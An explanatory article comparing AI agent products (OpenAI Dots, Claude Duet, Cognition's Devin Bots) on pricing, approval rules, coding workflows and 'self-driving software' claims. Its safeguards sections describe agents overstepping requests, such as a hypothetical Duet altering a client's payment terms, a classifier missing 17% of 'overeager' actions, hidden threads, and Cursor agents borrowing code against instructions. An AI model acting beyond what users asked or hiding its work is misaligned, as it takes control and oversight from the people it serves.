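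According to Voorhees, OpenAI thinks one Dot is enough because Astra is a strong generalist and users don't need specialized agents. But some users want to run several large projects at once without mixing them up, or to keep work separate from private life. Voorhees suspected that the real reason was a shortage of server capacity, and wanted a head Dot that coordinates others, each in charge of one project and its code and documents. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported at launch that users would soon be able to control several Dots, but in December OpenAI's help page still listed a limit of one personal Dot per Enterprise member.

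The media company Every had a more mixed experience in its early test. Its Dot usefully warned of a scheduling conflict, but it also repeatedly asked for permission and missed messages. Voorhees's account of the permission requests may differ from Every's because it described the first few days, when each request let the Dot do something new, and repeated requests are more tiresome. The missed messages are arguably worse, since a user who can't be sure that a message got through has to keep checking on the assistant.

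Both tests used early versions, and OpenAI has since changed the models. Neither test shows how a Dot performs on a software project that lasts weeks.

### Price and availability

On September 29, OpenAI began rolling out Dots to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and Business Premium, with a beta for Enterprise customers. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report of a new $500 tier, but the $100 plan also included a Dot.

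Dots came later to the cheaper Plus plan, which costs $20 a month. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported a trial with Plus subscribers on November 20. OpenAI then opened Dots to all eligible Plus subscribers on December 2. The same day, it added Dots to the Business Standard plan and launched Dots in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Users on personal plans must be at least 18. Only American subscribers can have a Dot buy things through ChatGPT Wallet.

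Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed billing enterprise customers for Dots from November 18, the day Dots came on by default, to January 14, 2027. The delay gives administrators eight weeks to see how much their colleagues use Dots before billing starts. Those who don't look may be charged in January for something they never chose to turn on.

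The current terms for individuals may not last either. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. According to oaoage, the usage allowance for Dots is also temporarily larger than normal, so the same $20 may buy less of a Dot's time later.

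## Claude Duet: Anthropic's work assistant and its link to Claude Code

Claude Duet is an app in which Claude monitors a person's work accounts, sends a message when something needs attention, and does jobs in the background. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) that the app is meant for small business owners and other professionals who have too much to keep track of.

Suppose a furniture maker sells sofas through Shopify, does the accounts in QuickBooks and answers customers by email. At seven in the morning, Duet sends a short brief about a hotel that hasn't paid for six armchairs, a customer who wants to know when a sofa will arrive, and two appointments that overlap on Thursday. The furniture maker asks Duet to chase the hotel for payment and goes into the workshop. Duet finds the invoice, drafts a reminder, and waits for approval to send it.

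### One conversation with several channels

Duet runs on the user's existing Claude account. It brings over Claude's memory, connected apps and skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of work), so it needs little setup. The user talks to it in one continuing thread, by text or voice.

Vonk (2026) went through Duet part by part in *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, after finding that Anthropic doesn't offer it in the Netherlands. Duet has a main thread and channels, which are separate threads for different topics. The channels share one memory. The furniture maker could have one channel for sales and another for the website. Voorhees wanted something similar from Dots.

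Claude's memory has become easier to inspect. In July, Anthropic replaced a daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since August, users have been able to edit or delete any entry, and the memory excludes topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them. Anthropic introduced these settings for Claude's chats and Cowork, but Duet draws on the same memory, so correcting a wrong entry there should also correct it for Duet.

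Duet works on a cloud computer with its own browser, even when the user's devices are off. It can use more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). One tab lists jobs in progress and another holds finished work, such as forecasts and slides. Only the user can mark a job as done.

Users can't yet watch the browser or take it over. If Duet compared timber prices using an outdated page on a supplier's site, the furniture maker would see only the finished comparison and might not notice the mistake.

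Users can't choose the model either. Duet always runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier and which costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. The lower cost probably made it easier to offer Duet without an extra fee.

### Checks every few hours

Duet's computer can work around the clock, but Duet checks the connected accounts only every few hours, so "always-on" is a slightly misleading label. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the launch coverage, reports that the publication Every used the label in a headline, while five other outlets reported the interval.

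Suppose Duet checks for messages every three hours, including at 9:00. At 9:15, a customer emails to change the fabric for a sofa. The workshop starts cutting the original fabric at 11:00, and Duet finds the email at noon, after the fabric has been cut. At that interval, a message waits an hour and a half on average. Meta's Muse checks about every 30 minutes, according to DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班* ("Claude launches the proactive agent Duet, its head still full of work"), so its average wait would be about 15 minutes.

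Anthropic chose the long interval to limit how much of a subscriber's allowance the checks use. *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the checks draw on the same allowance as ordinary conversations with Claude, and that larger jobs use more of it. Checking six times as often would find the fabric email sooner, but could leave the furniture maker with little allowance for anything else.

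Duet also has to decide which of its findings deserve a message. Vonk planned to imitate Duet with a Claude Code session and scheduled tasks, but expected the imitation to lack this judgment. A schedule is easy to copy, but Vonk would have to write down in advance what counts as important. A rule such as "report every email from a customer" would catch the fabric change along with dozens of thank-you notes.

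Anthropic warns that Duet may misread a conversation or misjudge how urgent something is. Dotson (2026) reported in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Duet won't treat personal errands, such as booking tickets, as urgently as work tasks.

### The user's approval

Duet can read, draft and prepare things without asking. Before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something, it shows the user exactly what it intends to do and waits for approval. It refuses to trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves.

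These rules are clear for office work but less clear for software, where the most consequential steps don't obviously fall under any of the four named actions.

| Action | Does Duet ask first? |
|---|---|
| Reading an email and drafting a reply | No |
| Sending the reply | Yes |
| Paying a bill, signing a contract or deleting a file | Yes |
| Buying shares or moving money between accounts | It refuses, even with approval |
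| Publishing a web app | Unclear from Anthropic's examples |
| Merging a PR | Unclear from Anthropic's examples |

Duet may well ask before publishing or merging, since Anthropic gives the four actions as examples and says more generally that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf. But a developer would want to know for certain before connecting Duet to a live website.

### The automatic classifier

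The other safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. It checks an action Duet is about to take and decides, without involving the user, whether it should go ahead. It is meant to stop Claude from doing things nobody asked for. Anthropic first used it in Claude Code's "auto mode", where it approves steps so that the programmer doesn't have to.

In the furniture maker's case, Duet might find that the hotel always pays late and try to shorten the hotel's payment terms in QuickBooks. The approval rule might not apply, because the change doesn't involve sending, paying, signing or deleting anything. The classifier should still block it, because the furniture maker asked only for a reminder.

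The classifier will not catch every such case. Anthropic reports in its own post about auto mode that the classifier missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (2026), which is also machine-written. In the same post, Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

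The rate applies only to bad actions, so it may be less serious in daily use than it sounds. If one action in a thousand went beyond the user's request, the classifier would let through about 17 such actions in every 100,000. The figure also comes from Claude Code, so the classifier could do better or worse on invoices and emails than on programming commands.

Anthropic gave Duet's model special instructions and added a second classifier that checks each message to prevent leaks of sensitive information. According to DoNews, health and financial details need the user's explicit permission, and Duet refuses outright to handle credit card numbers or identity documents. If a fraudster posing as a supplier sent a convincing email asking for the furniture maker's card number, Duet should still refuse.

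### Where one safeguard ends and the other begins

Anthropic says both that Duet checks with the user and that "actions are approved by our auto mode classifier". It doesn't explain how the two fit together, as The Stochastic Parrot pointed out on launch day.

The classifier might examine every action, including those the user has approved, in which case it could catch something that a busy user approved without reading. Or it might examine only actions that don't need approval, which would leave the user as the only check on payments and emails.

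The classifier might also determine which actions reach the user. That would be the riskiest arrangement, because the user would never see the request for an action the classifier wrongly judged harmless. Anthropic's published description is compatible with all of these arrangements.

When it launched Duet, Anthropic promised details of the safety design "in the coming days". None of the 12 posts from November 12 to December 2 on Anthropic's *Articles* (2026) page is about Duet, though the company may have published the details earlier or elsewhere.

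Duet never directly sees a user's passwords or sign-in tokens, so a prompt injection can't trick it into revealing them. Anthropic's own testers and an outside firm tried to break into the system before launch, and the company's public bug bounty program pays people who find further weaknesses. Anthropic cautions that its defenses are imperfect.

### What Duet does for software

Anthropic lists prototypes and web apps among the things Duet can build. Dotson reports that Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, also uses it to schedule user interviews and ship code, and that his team uses Duet to develop Duet itself. This is some evidence that Duet can handle real software, but Ahuja's team knows the product better than customers do. Dotson doesn't say how large the code changes were or how much correction they needed.

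Fortune reported that Duet can integrate with Claude Code, but it is unclear how a job passes from one to the other. Anthropic's announcement mentions Claude Code to explain Duet's safeguards, and the most detailed account of programming with Duet doesn't mention Claude Code.

That account is fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026), which a developer published eight days after the launch. In the developer's setup, the main thread has an overview of every project but no direct access to code. Each channel can access only the GitHub repositories the user adds to it. Channels start their own sub-threads, which write code in isolated cloud sandboxes. Claude's desktop app can also reach the user's own machines if the user allows it. The developer mostly uses this for testing and deployment after the coding is done.

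If the furniture maker wanted a page where customers could track their sofa orders, a "website" channel could have access to only the shop's website code. One sub-thread might build the page, and another might fetch each order's status from Shopify. The furniture maker could then try the page on a laptop before customers see it.

Restricting code access by channel also limits the damage from a prompt injection, since an agent in the "website" channel couldn't change the code for the workshop's stock system. But channels share a memory and can refer to one another, so information from one project could still turn up in another.

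The sandboxes may be Claude Code sessions that Duet runs behind the scenes. This might matter to a software team, though not to a furniture maker, because Claude Code gives programmers more control. Vonk explains that they can define their own sub-agents by writing a file for each one that describes it, gives its instructions and lists the tools it may use. When the main agent gives it a job, the sub-agent works separately and returns only the result. Vonk uses a sub-agent to review articles because it didn't write them, and a team could do the same with code.

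Vonk found no way in Duet's documentation for users to define such specialists. Duet does divide up work, as the developer's sub-threads show, but it decides how. A team that wanted an independent review of every change would have to ask for one each time and trust Duet to arrange it properly.

Anthropic has since released other products for managing code. Claude Ship, released on November 23, reviews and repairs pull requests and approves those that a team's policy allows. A team might let it approve corrections to help pages but not changes to payments. A week later, Anthropic opened a beta of Claude projects, in which a user starts one conversation and Claude runs the work in parallel threads. Together with Claude Tag in Slack, these products cover much of what Cognition puts into a single Bot. A company would have to set them up separately, though one that only wants help with reviews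 could use Ship alone.

### A developer's first impressions

The developer at fig.blue had also tried Muse, Dots and other assistants, but Duet was the first they found more useful than tedious. It replied faster than Opus 5.5 does in Claude's other apps. It created and organized the channels itself, so the developer no longer had to remember which agent was working on what. About a week after launch, Duet was replacing most of the developer's other AI tools.

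It sometimes ran threads without showing them, and sometimes failed to attach access to a repository. The invisible threads are more worrying, because the user can't easily check or stop work that doesn't appear on the screen. Losing access to the code is annoying but fairly safe.

The developer preferred Dots for voice and described Duet's voice feature as little more than speech-to-text. That may still be enough for some people. According to Dotson, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team talks through to-dos with Duet on walks.

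The reviewer already liked to arrange agents in this kind of hierarchy and acknowledges that Muse might suit other people better. The review describes how the work is organized more than how good the resulting code is.

### Who can use it

Duet is still a research preview. American subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans can join a waitlist, and Anthropic invites them in waves. Those invited can use Duet on iPhones, Android phones and Claude's website. At launch, Anthropic excluded its business plans, Team and Enterprise.

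An employee with a personal subscription could still try to connect a work inbox or code repository. If that worked, a persistent agent would be reading the employer's data under settings the employer hadn't chosen, so companies have good reason to decide on a policy before Duet reaches their own plan.

Anthropic gave no date for a wider release. Its release notes up to mid-November list no change to Duet after October 21, and its posts from then until December 2 don't announce one.

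## How the three products compare on the same software project

The table compares a Devin Bot, a personal Dot and Duet as of early December 2026. It draws on the makers' documents and accounts from reporters and early users.

| | Devin Bot | Personal Dot | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | A software team | One person, at home or at work | One professional or small business owner |
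| What the user delegates | A software project or a standing job | Goals and responsibilities of any kind | Watching work accounts, plus separate tasks |
| Who can share it | The whole team | Its owner only; specialist Dots for organizations are in pilots | Its owner only |
| What wakes it | A message, a schedule or an event such as a merged PR | A message or its own background research; interval undisclosed | A message or a check every few hours |
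| Models | Cognition's own and other labs' | OpenAI's, chosen by task | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| How it codes | Starts Devin agents, each on its own virtual machine | Uses its own computer or manages Codex threads | Starts sub-threads in cloud sandboxes; link to Claude Code undisclosed |
| When it must ask | The customer decides; default rules undisclosed | Before purchases, website sign-ins and the use of new tools; the owner can add rules | Before sending, paying, signing or deleting; rule for merging code undisclosed |
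| How customers pay | Undisclosed; Devin's paid plans start at $20 a month | Through a ChatGPT plan, from $20 a month | Through a Claude Pro or Max plan, at no extra charge |
| Who can get it now | Devin customers, though Cognition hasn't said whether that means all of them | Eligible subscribers to every paid ChatGPT plan from Plus up | Invited American subscribers to Pro and Max |

### Six weeks with two apps

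Suppose five people run a birdwatching app: two iPhone developers, a designer, a product lead and someone who handles customer support. A contractor wrote the Android version and has since left. The team changes the iPhone app about three times a week and wants an agent to update the Android app to match for six weeks. That makes 18 changes to consider, some of which require no work on Android.

In week three of the project, the designer decides that the Android app should keep its old map. In week five, the developer who set up the agent goes on holiday.

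What follows is a reading of the documents and of early users' accounts, not a test.

### With a Devin Bot

The developer gives the Bot access to both repositories and sets it to start whenever somebody merges a change to the iPhone app. On Monday, the first change adds a button for attaching a photo to a sighting. The Bot decides that Android needs the button too and assigns the work to a Devin agent, which writes the code, tries it in an Android emulator and opens a PR. According to Cognition's documentation, Devin can do each of these steps, and in Haga's account, a Bot went from a scheduled patrol to finished PRs.

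Shao notes that a customer who hands over a project must then decide which changes a Bot can make without approval. The birdwatchers might let it correct spelling and keep everything else for review. But neither developer works in Kotlin, the Android language, so each review will be slow, and they may miss mistakes that an Android specialist would catch. The team would have this problem with all three products. Somebody also has to publish each new version on Google Play, unless the team gives the Bot access to that account too.

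A Bot should handle both complications well. The designer can tell it about the map in Slack, and since everyone shares one memory, the next agent it starts should leave the old map alone. When the developer goes on holiday, the other four can keep using the same Bot and answer its questions.

The cost is unknown, and so is how reliably the Bot would remember decisions over a project more than four times as long as Haga's trial. By week six, the Bot might still be following the decision about the map, or it might have stored that decision as a preference that applied only to one PR.

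### With a Dot

The developer asks a personal Dot to follow the iPhone repository and reproduce the changes on Android, a task similar to OpenAI's example of improving an app. For the photo button, the Dot could open a Codex thread and report back when there is something to review.

It is less clear when the Dot would start, because OpenAI describes background research in connected apps but doesn't say how soon a Dot reacts to a merged change. The developer would be wise to ask it to check every morning. The Dot's Linux computer is an advantage because Google's tools for building Android apps run on Linux, but the Dot would need the developer's Mac to see how the photo button looks on the iPhone.

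The designer's decision in week three has to reach the developer's Dot. The designer can tell the developer, who passes it on, but if the designer tells their own Dot instead, the developer's Dot may never receive it. A ChatGPT Business workspace allows one personal Dot per member, so the team could have five, each with a different memory. Two of them might notice the photo button and both build it. The team would have to choose one Dot for the job and remember which one it was.

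The developer's holiday is harder to plan for. Colleagues can still review the PRs on GitHub, but OpenAI describes no way for them to take over someone else's Dot or answer its permission requests, which would still go to the developer's phone.

A specialist Dot would probably solve this, but only a few large customers are testing specialist Dots, and a company of five is unlikely to be one of them. The team could also reach its Codex usage limits.

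### With Duet

Access to Duet is the first obstacle, because Anthropic's launch terms excluded the plans most companies buy for their engineers. The developer would need an invitation on a personal subscription, and the company would have to agree to let that account handle its code.

Once inside, the developer could make a channel with access to both repositories, where Duet could read the iPhone code and write the Android version. Duet's checks every few hours would be frequent enough for this job, because Android users won't mind getting the photo button a day later. However, Anthropic says the checks cover connected apps and messages, and it is unclear whether Duet would treat a merged change as something that needs attention. The developer may have to point out each merged change, in which case Duet would be working as an ordinary coding agent.

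Testing probably involves the developer too, since it is unclear whether Duet's cloud sandboxes can emulate a phone. If they can't, the developer would have to test each version through Claude's desktop app, with the computer switched on. Duet might also merge code without asking, so the developer should set GitHub to block merges that a colleague hasn't approved.

With Duet, the designer has to go through the developer in week three, as with a Dot. In week five, nobody else can see the thread. All 18 changes count against the allowance the developer uses for everything else in Claude. Duet uses the same model for a spelling correction as for the photo button.

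A team that prefers Anthropic would do better with Claude Tag and Claude Code than with Duet. Claude Tag already works in a shared Slack channel, and Claude Code can write the Android version. They lack some of Duet's convenience, but they remain available to the team when one of the developers is on holiday.

### What makes the difference

The products differ least in coding. In each product, a strong model gets a small, well-defined job, works on it in the cloud and returns a change for review. An engineer who saw only the finished photo button might not be able to tell which product made it.

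The three products differ more in what surrounds that work. The birdwatchers need something that notices a change, remembers what the team decided and can get an answer from whoever is at work that day. A Bot fits because Cognition designed it to belong to a team and a project. A personal Dot or Duet belongs to one person, so the project depends on that person's attention, availability and subscription.

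A company might reasonably pay for both Dots and Devin Bots, because a personal agent like the product lead's Dot reads its owner's email and might spot requests from Android users that the Bot would miss.

The products also differ in cost, though less clearly. Cognition advertises that Devin matches the performance of the best models for up to 60% less by mixing several of them. If Bots save as much, this would matter to a company with hundreds of projects. But for 18 small changes, the developers' review time could easily cost more than the computing.

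The team might not need a Bot. Cognition already offered recurring sessions, so an ordinary Devin could look for new iPhone changes every day and open a PR for each. That would cover most of the work in these six weeks. The Bot would be more useful if the work grew, for example if the team decided to rebuild the Android app while keeping it current.

### People who have tried more than one

Few engineers have published direct comparisons, probably because Bots are less than three weeks old and Duet has a waitlist. Haga's account covers only a Bot, and Voorhees tested only a Dot.

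The most useful comparison is fig.blue's, which compares Duet with Muse and Dots. The reviewer liked Duet's speed and channels, and that it never asked for passwords. Duet used Claude's existing connections to other services and discouraged the reviewer from handing over anything more. Muse stores passwords where the agent can't see them, but the reviewer worried that it could still enter them on an untrustworthy site. For the birdwatchers, password handling would matter most at the end, when somebody has to sign in to Google Play to publish the app.

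The review appeared on October 29, before Devin Bots existed and before OpenAI changed the models behind Dots. It also describes only one person's way of working, so it doesn't show how an agent handles different instructions from a designer and two developers. The reviewer says someone could build a similar setup with "ducttape and API credits". If so, a rival could fairly quickly copy what the reviewer liked best about Duet.

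### Are they really competitors?

Fortune's grouping makes sense for Dots, which can manage Codex threads much as a Bot manages Devins. It makes less sense for Duet, because most engineering teams can't buy it and Anthropic didn't design it for them.

The companies also target different customers, which suggests that they are not competing directly. *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) reported an alliance with the consulting firm the day before Cognition launched Bots. McKinsey said of Devin that "it's a completely different thing to scale it across 2,000 developers". Citigroup has 14,000 engineers using Devin, according to its chief executive. A bank buying tools for that many engineers is unlikely to be choosing between Devin and Duet, an app for busy individuals.

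Two weeks later, when OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, Fortune's Forlini named a different set of rivals, Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct, and didn't mention Devin.

Grok Bot arguably belongs in this group more than Duet does. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) describes an agent that a whole team can share in Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls, and that offers to take on work before anyone asks. Sales inquiries go to Cursor, the coding tool whose parent company SpaceX acquired in August at a $60 billion valuation. Because a team can share it, Grok Bot is closer to a Devin Bot in who can use it than a personal Dot is. But SpaceXSI emphasizes documents, presentations and web browsing, so the birdwatchers would probably still want a coding agent.

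Codex and Claude Code are Devin's closer rivals for now. Engineers already use them for the work Devin does, and Shao points out that improvements to either could give customers less reason to pay for Devin. When Cognition launched Devin Oncall, Rachleff and colleagues compared it with Codex, Claude Code and a product called CloudThinker on SREGym, which tests whether agents can find the cause of a fault in a running system and limit the damage in the same attempt. Devin Oncall resolved every case and was the fastest. Cognition ran the test itself and had an incentive to choose one that suited its product, but the products it chose for comparison suggest that it also sees Codex and Claude Code as rivals.

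Grouping the three products together may make more sense later. OpenAI would only have to offer specialist Dots for software to ordinary business customers to give the birdwatchers a real alternative to a Bot. Anthropic would have to do more with Duet, adding both a plan for businesses and a way for colleagues to share it. It might have little reason to do so, because Claude Tag is already in the Slack channel.

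## Scott Wu's "self-driving software" and the rival claims

When Cognition launched Devin Bots, its chief executive, Scott Wu, told Shao that "self-driving software is, I think, the direction that it's going", but added that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to". On this view, agents will do more of the work of building and running software, while people still decide what it should do. Wu's claim is hard to disprove because it describes a direction and gives no date. It is easier to test against what agents already do without help and who steps in when they can't.

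### Where the phrase comes from

Wu was comparing programming to driving by March 2025. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a broadcast interview, Wu likened Lovable and Bolt, two services that build apps from a description, to cruise control. They handle many tasks, but a person has to do the rest. Wu expected a fully autonomous version to follow, in which people describe what they want and step back, but said that complicated company code still needed engineers.

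Cursor, a rival coding tool, used similar words in early 2026. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by its researcher Lin, described an experiment with thousands of agents. Cognition said in its May 27 funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places*, that the world was shifting to "self-driving software development". In its next funding announcement, on September 8, it placed customers at "the dawn of the self-driving software era". On October 15, Rachleff and colleagues presented Devin Oncall, Cognition's product for investigating faults, as a step towards making customers' software self-driving.

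In May, Cognition used "self-driving software" to describe a way of making software in which engineers frame the problems and Devins write the code. A Bot that builds an Android app fits that meaning. By the fall, the term also covered software that is already running, which agents would watch, repair and improve, as a Bot does when it keeps response times down. A company could easily have one without the other. For example, its engineers might write all the code themselves and let an agent deal with failures at night.

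### Devin Oncall and its perfect score

Companies whose software must always work usually keep an engineer on call in case it fails. Oncall does the initial investigation in the engineer's place.

Suppose a hotel's booking site starts rejecting guests at three in the morning, ten minutes after a new version went out. The alert starts Devin, which reads the logs, error counts and recent code changes. The new version might have caused the failure, but so might a database that filled up overnight. To keep Devin from settling on the first plausible explanation, a second agent reads its reasoning as it works and looks for mistakes such as treating a coincidence as a cause. Devin can then fix the fault or open a pull request for an engineer.

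The 100% score comes from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test designed for this kind of work. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems running. The test sets up working applications, including a hotel reservation service and a social network, and then breaks them, for example by making one part of the social network listen on the wrong network port. At the same time, it introduces harmless disturbances to distract the agent. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then tries to repair the system, and automated tests check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

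Cognition's result covers SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults, whereas the full benchmark has 90 problems. Cognition tested Oncall itself and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. CloudThinker had also scored 100% on that leaderboard, so Oncall beat it only on speed.

The score is still impressive given how recently agents struggled with the same faults. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, one of the earlier combinations in Cognition's comparison, scored 45.1%. On the full benchmark, the older models that Clark and colleagues tested repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures. They did much worse when the cause was outside the application, such as in the operating system. Newer agents may well have improved, but a perfect result on 17 faults doesn't show that they have overcome this weakness.

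Real companies' systems are messier than the test. Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that agents facing old systems and huge amounts of data still stop too early, until an engineer tells them to investigate further. At AngelList, a platform for startup investing, Oncall found the correct cause 3.5 times as often as the company's own tool and handled half of the incidents from start to finish. Engineers presumably had some part in the other half. The 50% figure comes from a vendor's account of a customer, but it is a better guide to how far software repairs itself than the 100% figure.

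Even so, Cognition's Walden Yan called debugging live systems the biggest remaining weakness of coding agents, according to Buteau's notes on a 2026 podcast.

### Who is driving?

The car industry rates how much a vehicle does by itself on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a matching scale for programming. Wu's claim concerns the upper levels of that scale.

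| Level | What a person hands over | Example | The equivalent car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A planned change | Writing a function from its description | Steers and controls its speed, under constant supervision |
| 3 | A technical goal | "Add a caching layer" | Drives itself in some conditions, with a driver ready to take over |
| 4 | A broad responsibility in one field | "Ensure the reliability of the payment service" | Drives itself fully, but only within a limited area |
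| 5 | A broad responsibility in any field | "Ensure all our systems are robust" | Drives itself anywhere |

In 2025, Hassan and colleagues wrote that Devin, Codex and Claude Code were aimed at Level 3 and that Level 5 did not yet exist.

Some assignments that customers now give to Bots belong at Level 4. Keeping a service's response times under a limit, for example, is a broad responsibility in one field, and the Bot has to work out the individual goals itself. The supervision is closer to Level 3, however. The kickflow Bot chose its own improvements each morning, but it sent the doubtful ones to its Inbox and left finished PRs for engineers to review, whereas a Level 4 car doesn't need anybody ready to take the wheel.

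Another scale, in *Soei* (2026), shows this difference more clearly because it lists what people still check at each level. At the third level, an agent runs other agents and people inspect samples of the work. At the fourth and highest, the agent merges and releases code within a policy that people set, and people review the records. The kickflow Bot ran a team of agents, as at the third level, but the engineers expected to review its PRs, which is much more checking than that level requires. *Soei* also proposes that an agent should lose its level automatically if its results get worse, for example after a change of model. This would suit Bots because they use several models, and a Bot that earned a team's trust in November might be running on different ones by January.

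The analogy works less well for exceptions. A flooded road might stop a self-driving car without changing the passenger's destination, but difficult cases in a software project often change the goal. For example, the designer of the birdwatching app decided in week three to keep the old map, and nobody could have specified that at the start.

In Lin's experiment at Cursor, for example, agents spent a week building a web browser, at up to about 1,000 saved changes an hour, and needed no intervention once the system had started. But Lin had to rewrite the instructions between runs. When told only to implement the official browser specifications, the agents spent their time on features that hardly anyone uses. They also borrowed outside code for parts they were supposed to write from scratch. An early version's design could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the original instructions.

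Lin concluded that the taste, judgment and direction had come from people. This supports the second half of Wu's claim, but it also suggests that people have to keep choosing where to go throughout the work, rather than give one instruction at the start.

Responsibility is the hardest of these questions, and Cognition's slogan doesn't address it. Hassan and colleagues argue that somebody has to be responsible for the decisions in software, because its goals involve priorities and trade-offs between the people it affects. They also cite research which found that more automation often shifts the risk from mistakes in the work to mistakes in supervising it. People lose track of what the system is doing, and then have to take over at a bad moment.

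A cofounder of Reducto told Cognition that Reducto's engineers mostly don't get paged any more. That is a benefit to anyone who has been woken by a false alarm. But an engineer who hasn't handled a failure for six months may be slower to fix one that Devin can't. The company will still be responsible to its customers for that failure, regardless of who wrote the code.

### Does a better model make the product matter more?

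Wu also told Shao that the companies building products on top of AI models will profit, whereas many people in Silicon Valley expect better models to squeeze them out. He rejected the idea that models will improve until "nothing else will matter at all".

The reasoning is that capable agents need more direction and inspection than simple ones. A programmer who gets a suggested line of code only has to press a key to accept it. Someone who asks an agent to build an entire Android app has to set priorities and a budget, answer questions, and check whether the result works. Wu compared this to colleagues in an office, who use whiteboards and scratch paper as well as talking.

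Cognition's own engineers have made a good case for the other side. Rachleff and colleagues write that before recent models, companies selling agents for live systems had to support them with essay-length instructions, custom designs and specially trained models. As the models improved, much of this began to get in the way, and the companies had to remove it. They conclude that "the best core architecture is a really smart agent". The SREGym-Lite scores are consistent with this, since two companies' products reached 100% with the same model, GPT-6 Astra.

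Both arguments can be right about different parts of a product. The parts that make up for a weak model lose their value when a stronger one is released. But even a stronger agent needs permission to open the company's repositories and a record of what the team decided last month. Somebody will therefore keep selling the product around the model, but it doesn't have to be Cognition. Anthropic's Claude Tag already has separate permissions for each team, and OpenAI is testing specialist Dots with their own identities.

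Cognition answers that it can use every lab's models, which it compares on more than 100 categories of software work. OpenAI has little reason to offer its customers Claude. But supporting many models takes a lot of engineering work. In a customer interview that Anthropic published, Cognition said that roughly 50 to 70 of its engineers work on fitting the product to the models, because instructions and tools that suit one model may not suit the next.

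It also leaves Cognition dependent on its competitors. Anthropic or OpenAI could raise prices, or keep its best model for its own products for a few months.

Cognition's own models, the SWE series, give it some protection. By May, SWE-1.6 had become the most used model in Windsurf, Cognition's code editor, partly because it was fast and cheap. In July Cognition released SWE-1.7, which it advertised as offering top-level intelligence at a fraction of the cost. If these models can do the routine coding, Cognition has to buy less from the labs. The SWE models would not replace the labs' best models for difficult planning, where a Bot's mistakes probably do the most damage.

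Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, instead sold itself to SpaceX. The $60 billion valuation suggests that good models have not made the products around them worthless. But one of Cognition's best-known rivals is no longer independent, and other product companies may also lose their independence.

### What investors are paying for

Cognition's valuation was $48 billion when it launched Bots. It rose to $78 billion on December 3 in a funding round, the company's third of the year according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*. The revenue figures below are annualized, meaning that Cognition calculates what a full year would bring at its recent rate.

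| Announcement | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 | Over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | About 53 |
| September 8, 2026 | Over $2 billion | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | About 53 |
| December 3, 2026 | Over $3 billion | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | About 55 |

The last column barely changes. Investors tripled the company's value in six months mainly because its revenue almost tripled, and the launch of Bots doesn't seem to have made them willing to pay much more for each dollar of sales. They were already very optimistic, since a valuation of 50 times revenue only makes sense if the growth continues for years.

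None of these figures is a profit. Cognition pays some of the revenue to the labs for their models, and its announcements don't say how much. While the latest round was still under discussion, the AI critic Ed Zitron asked "Why does this company need $5bn", according to *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* (Dina, 2026). Cognition says it will spend the money on Bots and on security work, which now accounts for about a fifth of Devin sessions.

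Wu has offered a useful standard for judging such numbers. In July, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported his view that "tokenmaxxing" had gone too far. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Some companies had begun ranking employees by how many they used, which rewards consumption regardless of results. Wu thought it reasonable to measure AI use, but wanted companies to judge employees by their output.

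Cognition's own announcements rely heavily on usage figures. In September it published a chart of monthly Devin usage, measured in units of computing. In December it reported a somewhat better measure, 95% growth over three months in the number of Devin PRs merged each day, though merged PRs can be trivial. In the same announcement, it said that the retailer Gap had recovered millions in sales that it would have lost to downtime. This claim is much closer to a measure of output, but it depends on an estimate of how long the site would have been down without Devin.

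### Will there be fewer engineers?

Wu and several rivals expect agents to write most of the code, but they disagree or are vague about how many engineers will be left.

**Engineers direct the agents.** Cognition itself holds this view. It wrote in May that it expected "a world with many more software engineers", and in September that they would act increasingly as architects. AI Directory summarized a May interview in which Wu said that Cognition had never thought of Devin as a replacement for people. The economic argument is that cheaper software creates more demand for it. In the 2025 interview, Wu predicted that people would soon have programs written to use only once, which would cost too much to be worthwhile at an engineer's hourly rate.

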